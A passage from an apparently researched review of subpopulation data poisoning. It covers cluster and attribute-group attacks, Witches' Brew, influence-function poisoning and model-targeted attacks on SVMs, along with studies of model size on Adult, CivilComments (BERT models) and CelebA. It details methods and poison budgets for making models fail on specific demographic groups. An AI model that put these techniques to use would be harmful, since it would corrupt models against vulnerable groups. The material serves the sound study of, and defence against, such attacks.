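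Jagielski and colleagues find it interesting that the attack on attribute groups works, since the model receives only pixels and no information about race or age. They take this as a sign that the model learns these properties by itself. In the small model, though, every layer except the last came from training on ImageNet, so the features that separate faces by age or race were there before the gender training began. The learned feature space partly reflects race and age, which helps to explain why the attack did real but limited damage to attribute groups.

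### Retraining the whole network

With the larger models, Jagielski and colleagues attacked only clusters. The next table gives target damage averaged over the worst five clusters, and the collateral damage of the same attacks at α = 1, all in percentage points. (For the small UTKFace model, the collateral figure may include attribute groups.)

| Dataset and network | Clean accuracy | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 | Collateral damage |
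|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Conv | 80.3% | 16.3 | 32.7 | 48.0 | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16, all layers | 86.3% | 29.4 | 61.6 | 62.7 | 1.3 |
| UTKFace, VGG-16, last layer only | 84.6% | 9.4 | 13.2 | 33.5 | 0.3 |
| UTKFace, VGG-16, all layers | 96.3% | 24.4 | 38.5 | 43.2 | 2.9 |
| IMDB, BERT, last block only | 88.9% | 1.4 | 2.9 | 6.1 | −0.3 |
| IMDB, BERT, all blocks | 91.3% | 3.5 | 12.9 | 30.3 | 0.5 |

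The largest losses were on CIFAR-10, where the worst cluster lost 73.8 points at α = 1 and 74.2 at α = 2. Jagielski and colleagues report that 126 poison images, about half a percent of the victim's training set, were enough to do damage on this scale. These results are much more reliable than the ones on census records. The ten worst clusters lost 51.8 points on average at α = 1, and clusters of their size should have around 70 test images each, far too many for chance to produce such a drop.

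On all three datasets, the attack did more damage when the developer retrained the whole network. Jagielski and colleagues suggest that larger models may learn more boundaries specific to particular groups. Size is only one possible explanation, because the two versions of VGG-16 on UTKFace have the same number of parameters, as do the two versions of BERT. The versions differ in how many of those parameters the training can change. Severi and Oprea, who co-wrote the paper with Jagielski, say in their class notes on it, *Poisoning attacks* (2021), that it is hard to draw conclusions about model size because several factors are involved, including the variance in the training data. Gupta and colleagues later studied that question with named groups.

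Film reviews were the hardest to attack. With the small version of BERT, even the worst cluster lost only 4.9 points at α = 1, though it lost 20.3 at α = 2. With the fully retrained version, the worst cluster lost 20.4 points at α = 1 and 50.6 at α = 2. Part of the difference from photographs may come from how the clusters were chosen. Because BERT was slow to train, Jagielski and colleagues tested only a sample of clusters, drawn from those on which the model had low, medium and high confidence. The worst cluster in a small sample will usually lose fewer points than the worst of 100.

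As with the census records, a small rise in the error rate outside the target group can still add more errors than the attack causes inside it. On the fully retrained UTKFace model, a rise of 2.9 points over roughly 6,000 test faces adds about 175 errors. A cluster among the worst five had about 38 training members, and so perhaps 33 test members, and the attack caused the model to misclassify about 13 of those. On CIFAR-10, the same calculation gives about 130 extra errors outside the cluster and 45 inside.

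### When the surrogate has a different architecture

ClusterMatch, unlike FeatureMatch, requires the attacker to build a surrogate network. In most of the experiments, the attacker knew the victim's architecture. Jagielski and colleagues dropped this assumption in one test on CIFAR-10, where they formed the clusters from the features of a different network, ResNet-50, and attacked the fully retrained VGG-16. The table compares the worst five clusters from each source of features.

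| Source of the clusters | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, as used by the victim | 29.4 | 61.6 | 62.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 15.9 | 15.7 | 16.1 |

The attack does about three quarters less damage at α = 1. That loss seems larger than its published descriptions suggest: Jagielski and colleagues conclude that knowing the architecture helps but isn't necessary, and Severi and Oprea describe the loss as some degradation. Targeting clusters of raw pixels, which requires no network, caused 18.7 points of damage in the layer test, although the victim there was the smaller Conv.

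The ResNet-50 figures also vary surprisingly little. Four times as much poison made no difference, and the worst single cluster lost only about half a point more than the average of the worst ten. Every other CIFAR-10 attack in the paper did much more damage at α = 2 than at α = 0.5. The ResNet-50 figures may be plain error rates rather than increases in error. The clean VGG-16 misclassifies about 13.7% of CIFAR-10 images, so an error rate of 16% on the target clusters would mean the attack had barely worked. This is a guess, and the paper doesn't discuss the pattern. But one experiment with such odd results is weak evidence that cluster attacks carry over to unknown architectures.

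Much of the clusters' advantage may therefore come from knowing the victim's architecture. Jagielski and colleagues did not run the same test on faces, where they could have compared clusters with attribute groups. If attacks on clusters lost as much of their effect on faces as on CIFAR-10, an attacker who had to guess the victim's network might do better by choosing a target group by race and age.

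### What the face clusters contain

Jagielski and colleagues show six example clusters from UTKFace and describe three. One is mostly older white men. Another is mostly older women. The third is mostly men with beards or darker skin, and possibly includes some white men photographed in poor light. They say the clusters don't match human categories perfectly but show patterns that could fit an attacker's aims.

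In the third cluster, the network may have treated a beard, dark skin and a dim room alike because each makes the lower part of a photograph darker. Attacking this cluster to make the model fail on Black men would affect some of them, but it would also affect an unknown number of bearded white men and miss the Black men in other clusters. An attacker targeting a particular group needs to know both what share of the cluster belongs to that group and what share of the group falls in the cluster. The paper measures neither, and six examples are too few to estimate them.

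A tight cluster isn't necessarily meaningful to people. K-means tries to keep the spread within each cluster small, and *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) tests whether a small spread in a network's feature space indicates a meaningful group. It compares broad and narrow subsets of several datasets, including CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The broadest subset is the whole dataset, and the narrowest contains images that share both a label and an attribute. If spread reflected meaning, broader subsets would always have a larger spread, but in some cases they had a smaller one. A measure that doesn't rely on straight-line distance matched the subsets better. An attacker who uses k-means would therefore have to look through the photographs to find out what kind of group each cluster is.

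Jagielski and colleagues give no examples of what a cluster of film reviews contains. Telling praise from criticism doesn't require a network to group reviews of the same film, so its clusters may reflect tone more than subject. Such clusters would suit an attacker who wanted the network to misclassify some group of reviews, no matter which, but not one who wanted to target reviews of a particular studio's films.

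### Clusters as targets for other attacks

If the inputs in a cluster are close together in the network's feature space, they should also be easier to attack together by methods that don't involve label flipping. Jagielski and colleagues tested this with two existing targeted attacks. In both tests, the attacker tried to make the model misclassify 30 specific images that had the same correct label and were taken either from one cluster or at random. Because the random images also shared a label, this removed an advantage that clusters have in the other comparisons. The tests measured success only on those 30 images, so they don't show whether the attack would spread to unseen members of the cluster.

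Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, introduced the first of these attacks. It leaves the labels of the poison images correct and changes their pixels so slightly that a person checking the data would probably notice nothing. Geiping and colleagues imagine an attacker who wants a luggage scanner to classify one particular bag as safe. The attack works through the gradient, the list of changes in the parameters that a training example calls for. Write **t** for the gradient that the target image would produce if it carried the wrong label, and **p** for the sum of the gradients from the poison images with their correct labels. The attacker adjusts the poison to make

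$$1-\frac{\mathbf{t}\cdot\mathbf{p}}{\lVert\mathbf{t}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{p}\rVert}$$

as small as possible. The expression is 0 when the two gradients point in exactly the same direction, and training on the poison then has much the same effect as training on the mislabelled target.

With 30 targets, the poison has to work for 30 different gradients at once. That should be easier if the targets are similar, because their gradients will tend to point in similar directions. Jagielski and colleagues ran 24 attacks on CIFAR-10 with each kind of target set, using 500 poison images per attack. The table gives the percentage of the 30 targets that the poisoned models misclassified.

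| Target images | Best attack | Best five | Best ten | All 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, from one class | 30.0 | 15.3 | 11.4 | 7.2 |
| From one cluster | 95.1 | 38.2 | 26.4 | 13.4 |

On average, the attack misled about four of the 30 images in a cluster and two of the 30 random ones. Severi and Oprea's notes give only the best case, 95.1% against 30%, which makes the difference look much larger. The averages imply that the 14 least successful attacks of each kind misled about 4% of their targets. Some clusters are much easier to attack than a random set, but most seem no easier. Census records showed a similar pattern, in which a few very vulnerable clusters accounted for most of the advantage.

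Closeness may not be the only reason those few clusters were easy to attack. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, used the same attack on single CIFAR-10 images and found that some were much easier to attack than others. They tried to get each of 100 aeroplane pictures misclassified as each of the nine other classes, with eight trials per combination. The attack succeeded 78.9% of the time overall. It worked in every trial for 59% of the combinations, but in fewer than 40% of trials for another 17%.

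The images that the network had learned least reliably were usually the easiest to poison. To measure reliability, Xu and colleagues trained 100 clean networks and counted how often the networks classified each image correctly throughout training. Among aeroplane images, the attack succeeded 93.8% of the time on the 50 least reliable and 47.3% on the 50 most reliable. Clustering could group the less reliable images, since images that confuse a network in the same way may end up close together. Such a cluster would be easy to poison even if the closeness of its images made no difference.

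This explanation has limits. Among 200 aeroplane pictures chosen at random, the correlation between reliability and the attack's success was only −0.14, and the pattern disappeared on TinyImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes. Grouping easy images together would also mainly spread the results out, with some clusters above the random sets and others below, while the average stayed about the same. Instead, the average nearly doubled, which suggests that closeness itself has an effect. However, a good part of that increase comes from the single best attack. Without the best attack of each kind, the averages are 9.8% for clusters and 6.2% for random sets.

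The other attack uses influence functions, which estimate how changing one training example would alter the model's loss on a test example, without retraining the model. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, used them to alter training images imperceptibly. They attacked 591 test images one at a time, and changing two of the 1,800 training images flipped the model's answer on 77% of them. They also attacked 30 photographs of one author's dog together, and changing a single training image flipped the model's answer on 16 of them.

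Jagielski and colleagues repeated the 30-photograph attack on pictures of dogs from another dataset, with ten target sets from clusters and ten random ones. The best attack of each kind made the model misclassify all 30 dogs. Over the best five attacks of each kind, the success rate averaged 60% for clusters and 24% for random sets. Successful attacks also took fewer rounds of optimisation on clusters (250, or roughly 30 minutes) than on random sets (380, or roughly 45 minutes). These numbers rest on very few successes. One complete success adds 20 points to an average over five, so the other four random sets averaged 5%, and the 60% for clusters could mean three complete successes and two failures. The result agrees with the *Witches' Brew* test but adds little evidence to it.

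Influence functions can also make a subpopulation attack more damaging. On ten UTKFace groups and the small model, label flipping caused an average of 8.4 points of damage at α = 1. Poison images optimised with influence functions caused 38.6 points, so the choice of poison can matter as much as the choice of group. Each of these attacks took 5.4 hours to compute. A faster approximation took 40 seconds and caused 15.5 points. Neither method helped with the fully retrained network. Influence functions were too slow to use, and the approximation did less damage than label flipping (18.2 points against 23.5).

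## Thousands of groups under attack: what makes a group easy to poison

The comparisons of clusters with attribute groups on census records and on faces both used label flipping and reported only the groups it harmed most. To find out what easily poisoned groups have in common, Rose and colleagues used stronger attacks and recorded the result for every group they formed, including about 15,000 that took at least one poison point to attack.

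They kept the victim's model simple. A linear classifier multiplies each number in the input by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and answers "positive" if the total is above zero and "negative" if it is below. When each input consists of two numbers, the boundary between the two answers is a straight line. With more numbers, it is the flat equivalent in more dimensions. Write **w** for the weights, b for the constant, **x** for the input and y for its label, which is +1 or −1. The loss on one example is

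$$\max\{0,\;1-y(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}+b)\}$$

This loss is zero for a point safely on the correct side of the boundary, and it grows steadily as the point moves towards the boundary and past it. A linear classifier trained with this loss and a penalty on large weights is called a linear support vector machine, or SVM. Its loss has a single minimum, so it avoids the erratic results of neural networks, where more poison sometimes did less damage.

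### The difficulty measure

Rose and colleagues define the difficulty of an attack as the size of the smallest poison set that makes the model misclassify at least half of the group, divided by the size of the clean training set. A difficulty of 0.05 means that the attacker has to add one poison point for every 20 clean ones. Nobody knows the smallest possible poison set, so Rose and colleagues used the smallest one their attacks found.

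They chose a threshold of one half after first trying to get every member of a group misclassified. In those earlier runs, a few outliers often determined how hard a group was to poison. If 99 members are close together and one is far away, most of the poison may go towards misclassifying that one member, and the result would be a poor measure of how hard the group as a whole is to poison.

The difficulty measure divides the number of poison points by the size of the whole training set, while the poisoning ratio α divides it by the size of the group, so the two can rank groups differently. Suppose 200 poison points are enough to attack either of two groups in a training set of 10,000. The difficulty is 0.02 for both, but α is 2 for a group with 100 members and 0.2 for a group with 1,000. The difficulty measure suits an attacker who can add only a limited number of points in total.

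The measure does not account for collateral damage. It is also not useful for groups in which the clean model already misclassifies at least half the examples, because attacking them takes no poison. Rose and colleagues call these groups trivial and leave them out.

### Model-targeted poisoning

Their main attack comes from *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, which divides the attacker's work into two parts. The attacker first finds a target model, which is a set of weights that makes the desired mistakes. The attacker cannot install this model, so the rest of the work is to find poison points that lead the victim's own training to nearly the same weights. It proceeds one point at a time:

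1. Train a model on the clean data and all the poison chosen so far.
2. Search every allowed combination of input and label for the point where this model's loss exceeds the target model's loss by the most.
3. Add that point to the poison and go back to step 1, until the model misclassifies half of the group.

Each new point is one that the current model gets badly wrong and the target model handles well, so training on it moves the weights towards those of the target model. Unlike in label flipping, the poison points can have any features and any label, and need not resemble members of the group.

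The attack's designers proved that, for models like the SVM, it comes as close to the target model as the attacker likes if the attacker adds enough points. Write θ_c for the clean model, θ_p for the target model, and L for a model's total loss on the clean training set. After at most T poison points, the trained model's loss on any possible point exceeds the target model's by no more than

$$\varepsilon=\frac{R(T)+L(\theta_p)-L(\theta_c)}{\gamma\,T}$$

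Here γ is a constant for the given target and task, and R(T) grows roughly logarithmically with T. The loss difference, L(θ_p) − L(θ_c), is how much worse the target model fits the clean data than the clean model does. A larger loss difference requires more poison points to reach the same ε.

A related argument gives the minimum amount of poison. If training on the clean data and n poison points produces the target model, then the target model must have the lowest total loss on that mixture. It fits the clean data worse than the clean model does, so it has to make up the difference on the poison. Suppose that no single poison point can make up more than m. Leaving out the penalty on large weights, which the published theorem includes, this gives

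$$n\;\ge\;\frac{L(\theta_p)-L(\theta_c)}{m}$$

For example, with a loss difference of 300 and m = 3, the attacker needs at least 100 poison points, whatever method they use. *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) likewise found that, for most classifiers, poisoning can produce a given model only if the share of poison exceeds a threshold that the attacker can calculate.

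In the 2020 tests on three clusters of low earners from the Adult census data, the attack used only 12–16% more points than the calculated minimum for the SVM it produced. An attacker who wants to use fewer points would therefore gain more by choosing a better target model than by finding a better way to reach it.

Rose and colleagues use one group of points in a two-dimensional dataset to show how much the choice of target model matters. They ran the attack with two target models that both misclassify the whole group. To get half of the group misclassified, the attack needed 647 poison points with the target that fit the clean data worse, but only 87 with the one that fit it better. The attack tries to copy everything about its target, so with the worse target, it used most of its poison to reproduce mistakes unrelated to the group.

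To find good targets, Rose and colleagues flipped labels and trained many candidate models. They looked for candidates with error rates on the group from 50% to 100%, in steps of five points, and the lowest possible loss on the clean data. They then attacked each group in three rounds. The first round used these candidates as targets, and the second used the models produced by the first. The third used an older method, the KKT attack, which uses many copies of just two poison points to try to reach a target. The first round found the smallest poison set for 8,581 of the 12,317 artificial clusters and for all but three of the 2,736 census groups. The second round found the smallest set for the rest, and the KKT attack did so for none.

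In these attacks, the attacker knows the victim's full training set and every detail of training, which is more than the 2021 threat model assumes. The resulting difficulties therefore describe how exposed a group is to a very well-informed attacker. An attacker with only an auxiliary dataset would probably need more poison.

### Twelve thousand artificial clusters

Rose and colleagues generated two-dimensional datasets, which let a researcher plot the data and watch the boundary move. Each dataset consists of two clouds of points, one for each class. They used 13 distances between the centres of the clouds and 11 levels of label noise, which is the share of points with random labels. They generated ten datasets for each combination, or 1,430 in total.

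They split each dataset into 16 clusters with k-means and targeted only the points with negative labels, so a successful attack always turned negative answers into positive ones. Of the 22,880 clusters, 972 had no negative points and another 9,591 were trivial, which left 12,317 to attack.

K-means formed these clusters in input space, using the two coordinates of each point. A linear classifier has no hidden layers and therefore no learned feature space, so it draws its boundary in input space too. In this respect, the clusters are more like those from the last layer of an image network than clusters of raw pixels.

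How easy a cluster was to attack depended heavily on the dataset as a whole. When the two clouds overlapped or many labels were random, nearly every cluster was easy to attack. In one such dataset of 2,000 points, even the hardest cluster took only 70 poison points, a difficulty of 0.035. Attacks are easy there because no line fits the data well and many lines fit it about equally badly. In a well-separated dataset, the difficulties ranged from just over 0.05 to just under 0.36, so the hardest cluster took about seven times as much poison as the easiest.

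Separation also matters in attacks on overall accuracy. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (Suya, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proved for a simple one-dimensional case that linear models resist such attacks better when the classes are far apart, when each class has little spread, and when the attacker cannot use extreme points. These properties largely matched how much harm 3% poison did across six well-known datasets and a filtered version of one of them.

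### Why the loss difference predicts difficulty

To explain the variation within a dataset, Rose and colleagues compared the difficulty of each cluster with four quantities:

- the smallest loss difference between the clean model and any candidate model that misclassifies at least half of the cluster
- the clean model's accuracy on the cluster
- the clean model's loss on the cluster
- the cluster's share of the training set

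Only the loss difference correlated strongly with attack difficulty, and clusters with a small loss difference took little poison to attack. The study didn't test whether a combination of the other three would also predict difficulty.

The reason is easiest to see in *Poisoning Attacks and Subpopulation Susceptibility*, a 2022 interactive article by Rose, Suya and Evans that uses an earlier version of the experiment. In one well-separated dataset, a cluster at the outer edge of its cloud is easy to attack, because the line can tilt to misclassify it while leaving almost everything else on the correct side. A cluster in the middle of the same cloud took more than 800 poison points, because any line that misclassifies it also misclassifies many of its neighbours. The attacker needs enough poison to outweigh all of them.

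Accuracy, loss and size can't distinguish these cases because they describe the cluster but not what surrounds it. Rose and colleagues describe two clusters in one dataset that are about the same size and distance from the boundary. The clean model classifies both perfectly, but one required twice as many poison points as the other.

The same reasoning applies to attribute groups, although their geometry is different. Because each attribute value in the Adult data has its own column, changing the weight of the "divorced" column changes the total for every divorced person and for nobody else. Suppose that an attacker wants the model to misclassify divorced craft-repair workers. Raising the weights for "divorced" and "craft repair" by 1 each and lowering the constant by 1 has this effect:

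| Person | Change in the model's total |
|---|---|
| Divorced and in craft repair | +1 |
| Only one of the two | 0 |
| Neither | −1 |

The group moves towards "high income", people who share one attribute with it stay where they were, and everyone else moves towards "low income". The more high earners there are close to the boundary, the more loss this adds and the harder the attack is. The difficulty depends on what else has to change to misclassify the group, whether the attacker found the group with k-means or with a list of attributes.

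The loss difference also includes the loss on the group's own members, since they are part of the clean data. Misclassifying a very large group therefore makes the loss difference large, even when the model can separate the group perfectly from everyone else.

Part of the correlation follows from the choice of attack. The model-targeted attack tries to produce a particular model, and its designers had already proved that it needs more poison as the loss difference grows. The difficulty of a different kind of attack might correlate less closely with the loss difference. The minimum n is more general because it applies to any attack that produces the given target model. The loss difference is easier to measure than the difficulty. A developer who suspects that a group is exposed can train models that misclassify it and check how badly they fit the remaining data, without constructing any poison.

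Similar results exist for single images in neural networks. Xu and colleagues measure poisoning distance, the smallest single step along the gradient in the network's parameters that makes the network give a chosen wrong answer for an image. In eight of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the average distance was shorter for the wrong answer that was easiest to induce than for the one that was hardest. As with the SVM, the clean model's performance on the target was a poor predictor of the attack's success. The network's average confidence was at least 99.8% on each of two sets of aeroplane images, but an attack meant to make it classify them as birds succeeded 47% of the time on one set and 91% on the other.

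*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) relates the vulnerability of a single input to the number of examples needed to learn it. It conjectures that if the most efficient learning method needs n clean examples to classify an input correctly, no defence can tolerate more than roughly N/n poisoned examples in a training set of N. This fits the geometric picture, because an exception to the general pattern takes more examples to learn than a typical input and less poison to change. Rose and colleagues warn, however, that applying the conjecture directly to groups might overstate what an attacker can do.

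### Census groups with up to three attributes

In the second half of the study, Rose and colleagues returned to the Adult data, where a few clusters had been far more vulnerable than any attribute group in the original comparison. This time they tested only attribute groups. They took every combination of up to three attributes that occurred in both the training and test sets, such as people who never worked and have some college education. The attacker targeted only the low earners in each combination. This gave 4,338 groups, compared with 35 in the 2019 experiment.

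In 1,602 of these groups, the clean model already misclassified at least half of the low earners. That left 2,736 groups to attack, and some were much harder to attack than others. Attacking low earners who had never married took 1,490 poison points, or 9.5% of the 15,682 training records. Attacking low-earning divorced craft-repair workers took 281, or 1.8%. The clean model classified both groups perfectly.

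Loss difference again correlated strongly with difficulty, while accuracy, loss and size did not. The never-married group is presumably much larger than the group of divorced craft-repair workers, so it may have needed less poison per member. Gupta and colleagues later scaled the amount of poison to group size and found that larger groups suffered more. The two results don't conflict, because the studies tested different things.

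The study does not rank clusters against attribute groups, since the clusters came from artificial data and the attribute groups from Adult. The three Adult clusters in the 2020 tests allow a rough comparison, because the attack, the training records and the type of model were the same. Those tests reported accuracy at several stages of each attack, which shows roughly when half of the cluster was misclassified:

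| Target on Adult (low earners only) | Poison points for 50% error | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster 0 | about 750 | about 0.05 |
| Cluster 1 | between 420 and 840 | 0.03 to 0.05 |
| Cluster 2 | fewer than 430 | below 0.03 |
| Never married | 1,490 | 0.095 |
| Divorced, craft repair | 281 | 0.018 |

The clusters fall between the two attribute groups. Three clusters are too few to establish much, especially since the experimenters chose ones that the clean model classified perfectly. Still, the results show no sign that clusters are easier targets than attribute groups when the model is linear and the poison is strong.

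Adult also shows that a dataset can resist poisoning as a whole and still contain vulnerable groups. In tests by Suya and colleagues, 3% poison raised the SVM's overall error rate only from 21.5% to 24.7%. The attack on divorced craft-repair workers used less than 2% poison and raised that group's error rate from zero to at least 50%.

### Ambient positivity

The loss difference is abstract, and a developer might prefer a warning sign that is visible in the data. Rose and colleagues propose ambient positivity, which is the share of positive labels among everyone with the group's attributes, including the high earners whom the attacker leaves out. In an invented example, 200 people have the same occupation and education, and 50 of them earn more than $50,000. The ambient positivity of the low earners in this group is 50/200, or 0.25.

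The high earners help the attacker. Suppose the clean model predicts a low income for all 200 people. A target model that predicts a high income for all of them gets the 150 low earners wrong but the 50 high earners right, so it makes only 100 more errors than the clean model. With the same 150 low earners but only 10 high earners, ambient positivity would be about 0.06 and the target model would make 140 more errors. A higher ambient positivity therefore tends to mean a smaller loss difference.

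Rose and colleagues observed that the attack tended to need less poison when a group's ambient positivity was higher. They saw this among selected Adult groups that each made up 1–2% of the training set and that the clean model classified perfectly. The pattern agrees with the earlier point that a mixed group's majority label is easier to overturn.

Ambient positivity does not explain differences in difficulty between groups with similar values. Among groups with values between 0.2 and 0.3, again of similar size and perfectly classified, the difficulty of poisoning still varied widely. The measure counts high earners who share the group's attributes but leaves out everyone else a change in the weights would affect. Rose and colleagues did not test it on the artificial clusters, where it would mostly have reflected the label noise they had added.

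### Two groups of female clerical workers

Two of the Adult groups consist of women in clerical jobs who earn $50,000 or less. They differ only in relationship status, recorded as "not in family" for one and "unmarried" for the other. The clean model classifies everyone in both groups correctly.

| | Not in family | Unmarried |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the training set | 1.3% | 1.1% |
| Difficulty | 0.07 | 0.02 |
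| Poison points, out of 15,682 records | about 1,100 | about 310 |
| Equivalent poisoning ratio α | about 5.4 | about 1.8 |

Attacking the "not in family" group took more than three times as much poison. The original label-flipping experiments stopped at α = 2. At that budget, this stronger attack could have reached 50% error on the unmarried women but not on the others.

Rose and colleagues do not explain the gap. One possible explanation is that many more low earners outside the group have the status "not in family" than "unmarried", so changing the weight of the "not in family" column would affect more people and add more loss. Whatever the reason, an attacker would have had little chance of predicting from the groups' descriptions which was easier to poison. An attacker who cares about one particular group has to accept its difficulty, but one willing to harm either group of clerical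 workers could save nearly 800 poison points by testing both.

### How far the results reach

The measured difficulties are upper limits, because a better attack or a better target model could succeed with fewer poison points. The improvement might be larger for some groups than for others, which could change how the groups rank by difficulty.

Some of the Adult groups were also tiny. A combination of attributes counted as a group if it appeared in both the training set and the test set, so a group could have a single test member, and an attack on it would succeed by changing one person's prediction. Such small groups add noise to all the correlations and could hide a modest effect of group size. Every attack on Adult aimed to make the model predict high income for low earners, so the experiments don't show how much poison it would take to make it predict low income for a group of high earners.

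The largest uncertainty is whether the findings apply to neural networks. Rose and colleagues argue that they may, because a network's layers turn the data into features that a linear boundary can often separate. If the groups keep their relative positions in that feature space, the same geometry should determine which are easy to attack. This argument is strongest for systems like the smaller face model from the 2021 experiments, where the developer retrained only the last layer, a linear classifier, on top of fixed features.

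In a similar test, Suya and colleagues trained linear models to tell trucks from ships using features from several image networks. With features from better-trained networks, the two classes were further apart and poisoning reduced overall accuracy less. The correlation between their measures of separation and the rise in error was −0.98. They expect both separation and the group's position relative to the rest of the data to matter in attacks on groups.

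When a developer retrains every layer, the poison can also change the features, so a group that started in the well-protected middle of its class may not stay there. A network can also curve its decision boundary around a group that no straight line could isolate. The SVM experiments include neither effect, so their difficulty figures are not reliable estimates for a fully retrained network.

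## Named groups in larger models

Gupta and colleagues provide some of the missing evidence on neural networks. In 1,626 poisoning experiments, they attacked the same groups in models of different sizes. They used only attribute groups, because a real attacker is more likely to care about a meaningful property of the data than about a region of feature space. They did this even though they read the 2021 results as showing that attribute groups are harder to poison than clusters.

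### Building groups from annotations

The general method uses yes-or-no annotations, such as "young" or "beard". With m annotations, every example has one of 2^m combinations of answers, and each combination is a possible target. Gupta and colleagues applied this method to three datasets, with some differences.

In the Adult dataset, which has 32,561 training records, the groups are combinations of ethnicity, gender and education. The experiment used 63 groups, each with at least 100 training records, so it included the common combinations that the 2021 experiment left out. The models were multilayer perceptrons, a basic kind of neural network, and varied in the number and width of their layers. Logistic regression, a linear classifier, was a baseline.

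CivilComments contains internet comments, 269,037 of them for training, which the model must classify as toxic or non-toxic. Each group combines the correct label with an annotation for a religion, gender, race or sexual orientation. This gives 36 groups, four of which were too small to use. One group consists of non-toxic comments that mention Buddhists, and flipping their labels would teach a moderation filter to block such comments. Flipping the labels of toxic comments about Buddhists would let abuse through. The groups overlap, since a comment can mention both women and Christians. Gupta and colleagues used the pretrained language models BERT Tiny, BERT Small, BERT Medium and DistilBERT.

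The models were ResNet18 (11 million parameters), ResNet50 (26 million) and ResNet101 (45 million). They predicted gender on CelebA, which has 162,770 training photographs. Each group was a combination of hair colour, age, skin tone, build and whether the person had a beard. Of the 32 possible combinations, nine had enough images (at least 100 for training and 10 for testing).

None of the nine CelebA groups has a beard. If the groups included men, at least one bearded group should have met the 100-image minimum, so the groups may contain only women, although the paper doesn't say so. In that case, all the images in a CelebA group would share the same correct label, as all the comments in a CivilComments group do by design, but the Adult groups include both high and low earners.

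The term "larger" is relative, because DistilBERT, the largest of the four language models, is a compressed version of the 110-million-parameter BERT that Jagielski and colleagues had already attacked in 2021.

### Flipping existing labels

Gupta and colleagues' attacker flips labels already in the training set, as a dishonest annotator could, whereas the 2021 attacker adds mislabelled points. For a group with 300 clean members at α = 2, flipping 200 labels leaves two thirds of the group's labels wrong, the same fraction as adding 600 mislabelled points.

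The two attacks differ more if the model struggles to distinguish the group from similar examples outside it. Suppose the model barely distinguishes the 300 members from 1,000 correctly labelled examples outside the group.

| | Flip 200 labels | Add 600 points |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels within the group | 200 of 300 (67%) | 600 of 900 (67%) |
| Wrong labels among all the similar examples | 200 of 1,300 (15%) | 600 of 1,900 (32%) |

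A model learns from the first row if it separates the group from its surroundings, and from the second if it doesn't. Against groups that the model hardly distinguishes, flipping labels is therefore weaker than adding points at the same α. Flipping is also limited by the group's size, whereas the attacker can add any number of points.

### Capacity and rare groups

Large datasets have a long tail, meaning many kinds of example that each occur rarely. Gupta and colleagues build on a 2020 theory by Vitaly Feldman, which treats the data as a mixture of many groups. Some groups may have only one training example, so a model can get such a group right only by memorising that example, and larger networks have more room to memorise.

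Gupta and colleagues therefore expect larger networks to show more local dependence, meaning that the answer for an input depends mainly on the labels of its own group. Their theorem covers the extreme case, where the model gives every member of a group the group's majority label, so flipping more than half of a group's labels changes the answer for all its members.

They illustrated this with artificial two-dimensional data in which each class consists of many small clusters. When they poisoned one cluster at α = 2, the boundary of a logistic regression model barely moved, because nearby clusters with correct labels held it in place. A network with two layers of 300 units bent its boundary around the poisoned cluster.

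However, memorisation alone does not produce target damage, which counts errors on unseen members of the group. The model also has to extend the wrong labels to new inputs. A large model could instead store each wrong label as an isolated exception and still classify new members correctly. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) shows that memorised labels can determine little about how a network classifies new images. Networks that had memorised the same random labels agreed on the training images but differed substantially on unseen ones.

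Extra capacity can even protect a model when the wrong labels are scattered. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained two-layer networks on arithmetic problems, many with wrong answers. The networks memorised the wrong answers faster than the right ones, but the larger networks tended to do better on new problems with suitable settings. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, flipping 5% of the labels in a set of handwritten digits lowered the accuracy of two linear models by 2.4 and 2.8 points. A random forest, which combines many decision trees and can fit far more complicated patterns, lost at most 0.75 points at any of the three poisoning levels.

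The difference probably depends on whether the wrong labels form a pattern. Scattered errors contradict the correct labels around them. But if two thirds of the harmless comments about Buddhists are labelled "toxic", "comments about Buddhists are toxic" is a simple rule that fits most of the group. A model with enough capacity can learn this rule without changing its other answers if it can recognise the group.

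### Damage by model size

The next table shows how much more target damage the largest model suffered than the smallest, averaged over the groups in each dataset.

| Dataset | Extra damage at α = 1 | Extra damage at α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 82% | 89% |
| CivilComments | 27% | 45% |
| CelebA | 0% | 22% |

These figures are relative. For example, if the smallest CivilComments model lost 20 points on average, a 45% larger loss would be 29 points.

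A larger model usually starts out more accurate, so it has more accuracy to lose. To check whether this explains the result, Gupta and colleagues also compared accuracy after poisoning. At α = 2, DistilBERT was less accurate than BERT Tiny on 21 of 32 CivilComments groups, and the largest CelebA model was less accurate than the smallest on six of eight. Attacks can therefore leave larger models less accurate than smaller ones, but not consistently. Chance could explain these counts, since a fair coin would give at least 21 heads in 32 tosses about once in 18 attempts, and at least six in eight about once in seven. The CivilComments groups also overlap, so they amount to fewer than 32 independent tests.

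The 2024 experiments are better evidence about model size than the 2021 comparison because they test small and large versions of similar networks on the same poisoned data. The 2021 comparison mostly varied how many layers the developer retrained. The size effect is clearest on Adult, where the models are simplest, and weakest on CelebA.

### Small, medium and large groups

Target damage differed greatly between groups, which the averages don't show. In the smallest groups, it averaged only 4 points in CivilComments and 9 in CelebA, even with heavy poisoning. The largest groups had high target damage at every model size, and at α = 2 the models differed by only 2 points on CivilComments and 1 on CelebA.

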